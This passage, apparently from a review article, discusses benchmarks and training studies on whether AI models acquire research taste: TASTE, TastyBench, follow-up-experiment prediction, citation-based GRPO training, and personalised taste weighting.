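The 19 models came out between October 2025 and July 2026, a period of rapid progress in mathematics. The five released before March averaged 50% on TASTE, and the ten released in June and July averaged 52%. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the leaders on agentic benchmarks.

If getting better at checkable tasks also improved research judgment, the newer models should have scored closer to the experts. If they had closed half the gap, their average would be about 64%. A test of this size would have detected that, though it could easily miss a gain of 5 points. The flat scores are therefore evidence against strong, automatic transfer, but a weak effect is still possible. They are consistent with the view in Redwood Research's forecast that judgment improves slowly and doesn't transfer well.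 Like other comparisons of frontier models, they can't isolate the effect of math RL.

The newest model in the paper is Opus 5, so the scores don't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 or the internal models behind the mathematical results of October and November.

In the LessWrong discussion, the author distinguishes research taste that a metric can grade from research taste that it can't, and calls transfer between the two uncertain. The author expects developers to train the first kind by default, and doubts that progress on one test of the second kind would generalize widely, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did.

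Good judgment about ideas matters less where a metric exists, because an agent can try many ideas and keep the one that scores best. Anthropic reports an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to make a model less deceptive. The agents' best method closed more of the gap to a perfect safety score than experienced researchers' ideas did. Agents can evidently do useful safety research without judging proposals well if they have the resources to test them all. However, Owen and Bye's agents failed even with a metric.

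### Predicting citations and missing experiments

An earlier test, *TastyBench* (2025), used citations instead of opinions. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models by how many citations each gained per month over 15 months. A model read short summaries of two papers' approaches at a time and chose the better project to pursue. *TastyBench* turned these choices into a second ranking and correlated it with the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when the prompt told them to care only about citations. Gemini reached a correlation of 0.525 when it saw each paper's full introduction and methods, which often hint at the results.

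With 38 papers, a correlation has to exceed about 0.3 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so the test would miss a modest ability. *TastyBench* has no human baseline, and it acknowledges that citations may reflect a team's prestige or computing budget. Every paper in the set had succeeded well enough to be published and collect 20 citations, so the test can't show whether a model recognizes a project that will fail, which the agents in the shadow evaluations most needed to do.

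*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* (2026) tests how well models choose follow-up experiments after a first result. The study hides every claim except the main one in each of four AI safety papers, then asks a model to propose up to 64 follow-up experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 then judges which of the hidden experiments the proposals match.

| Paper | Hidden claims | Fable 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 | Found by any model |
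|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Spec Midtraining | 8 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 8 |
| Prefill Awareness | 12 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 8.8 | 10 |
| Alignment Pretraining | 9 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 7 |
| Conditional Misalignment | 7 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2 |

Fable 5, the best model on TASTE, found fewer hidden claims than the older Sonnet 4.6 on all four papers. Each result averages only four samples, so most of these differences are within the noise. The number of claims found varied more between papers than between models. On Conditional Misalignment, five of the seven hidden claims concerned a single technique, and models rarely found them even after the researchers revealed the first one.

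The scoring rewards breadth more than judgment. A model that lists every routine check is not penalized for 50 pointless proposals, although a researcher could run only a few. The model can also lose credit for a good experiment that the paper's authors didn't think of.

A commenter found an error in the study's first figure, which listed Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as having memorized the paper Alignment Pretraining. The paper appeared in December 2025, after Haiku's release and after the end of Sonnet's training data, so neither could have seen it. The study had only asked the models whether they recognized the text. The study's author later gave seven models just the paper's title, and none could name any of its six authors. The author and the commenter agree that memorization doesn't explain the results. The commenter worries more about the small number of papers and samples, and about whether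 the prompts drew out the models' full ability.

### Training directly on citations

None of these tests involved training. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* tests whether a model can learn judgment when the reward is for judgment itself. The dataset contains 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and publication date. In each pair, one paper leads the other by at least eight citations and by at least 30%. A model reads both titles and abstracts, reasons, and predicts which paper has more citations. The training uses GRPO, as in math RL, with citation counts in place of an answer key.

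The evaluation shows the model each pair of options in both orders and counts an answer only if the model gives it both times, so independent guesses would score 25%. The table shows results for Qwen3-30B.

| Test (scores in %) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 1,000 pairs | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Papers published in 2025, after the training data | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Review scores at the conference ICLR | 76.8 | 88.5 |
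| Biology preprints | 65.0 | 70.6 |
| Physics, after training on computer science only | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Mathematics papers, after training on computer science only | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Solving math problems (MATH) | 79.1 | 79.5 |

The gains on 2025 papers persisted for papers published after the starting model's release, so the model can't just have remembered which ones became famous. Judgment also carried over partly between fields. Training on computer science alone produced between a third and a half of the improvement in other fields that the full training set did, though it used about a tenth as many pairs. The gain in biology amounts to nine pairs and could be due to chance. The ICLR test is easy because it compares submissions from the top and bottom tenth of reviewers' ratings.

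Some of the improvement probably comes from more consistent verdicts. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 5.3% before training and 61.9% afterwards. The first score is far below guessing, which means the model usually changed its verdict when the order of the papers was swapped. The reported scores don't show how much of the gain came from consistency and how much from better judgment.

Training on hundreds of thousands of comparisons left the model's ability to solve math problems almost unchanged (last row of the table), and the same was true of Qwen3-4B. Judging papers and solving math problems seem to draw on largely separate skills in these models, at least when transfer is measured from judging to math. The study didn't test the opposite direction, in which a model trains on math and then judges papers.

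However, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% on the main test, within the noise of the specialized model's 82.7%. Perhaps broad training is enough to teach a large model what gets cited. But the test's papers date from 2024 or earlier, so GPT-5.4 may have been trained on many of them and on later work that cited them. The study doesn't report GPT-5.4's score on the 2025 papers.

The researchers then used a small judge trained on citations to reward a 30-billion-parameter model for its research ideas. The model read a paper, proposed several follow-up projects and received a higher reward for those the judge preferred to its other proposals. Three strong language models preferred the trained model's ideas to the starting model's in 81.5% of comparisons. With an untrained judge, the figure was already 73.0%, so citation training accounts for a small part of the gain. The evaluators also used the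 same criterion as the reward, which idea would be cited more, and nobody carried out any of the projects. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, 2026) finds that strong models' ideas are reasonable but cover a narrower range than people's. Rewarding a model for ideas that one judge prefers could narrow that range further.

Citations are a weak measure of a project's value, because they favor fashionable topics and some important papers go unnoticed for years. Gains of 8 points or more remained when comparing papers by the same computer scientist, which makes an author's reputation a less likely explanation but doesn't remove the effect of fashion. A bigger problem is that abstracts usually include results, which people don't have when they choose a project. The raters in TASTE didn't have them either. A model could learn to recognize impressive results and still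 be unable to tell which proposals would lead to them.

### Whether there is one standard to learn

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* treats taste as the shared verdict of a research community. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, treat it as partly personal. They asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals, and some of them had opposite preferences about the same pair. Their model first scores every proposal on six criteria, such as novelty and generality, and then gives each researcher a separate set of weights:

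preference for A over B = sum of (weight × difference between A and B on that criterion) + adjustments for special cases

Suppose idea A beats idea B by 2 points on novelty and loses by 2 on generality. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.6 and generality 0.4 prefers A by 0.4, while a colleague with the weights reversed prefers B by the same amount, though neither has misread anything. With 15 comparisons from each researcher, the system could reproduce such conflicting preferences.

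If much of taste works like this, no model could match every expert, and a reward based on pooled labels would teach an average view that few of them hold. A few examples of a particular person's choices could then help a model more than a great deal of general training. Kimi K3 improved on TASTE after seeing examples, but this may not support the idea, because Baig and colleagues found that models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as which techniques a researcher tended to like.

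Fan and colleagues also offer a way to avoid the problem with abstracts. During training, a "teacher" is given what happened after each proposal, including results, later papers and community reactions. It uses this information to correct the written scoring guide followed by a "student", which is given only what was known at the start. For example, if the student gave a high novelty score to a proposal whose claims turned out to be unsupported, the teacher can revise the guide to require more evidence. The model's weights never change, so this isn't reinforcement learning, but the same information could in principle supply a reward. Collecting it takes as long as the research does, a delay that training on mathematics avoids.
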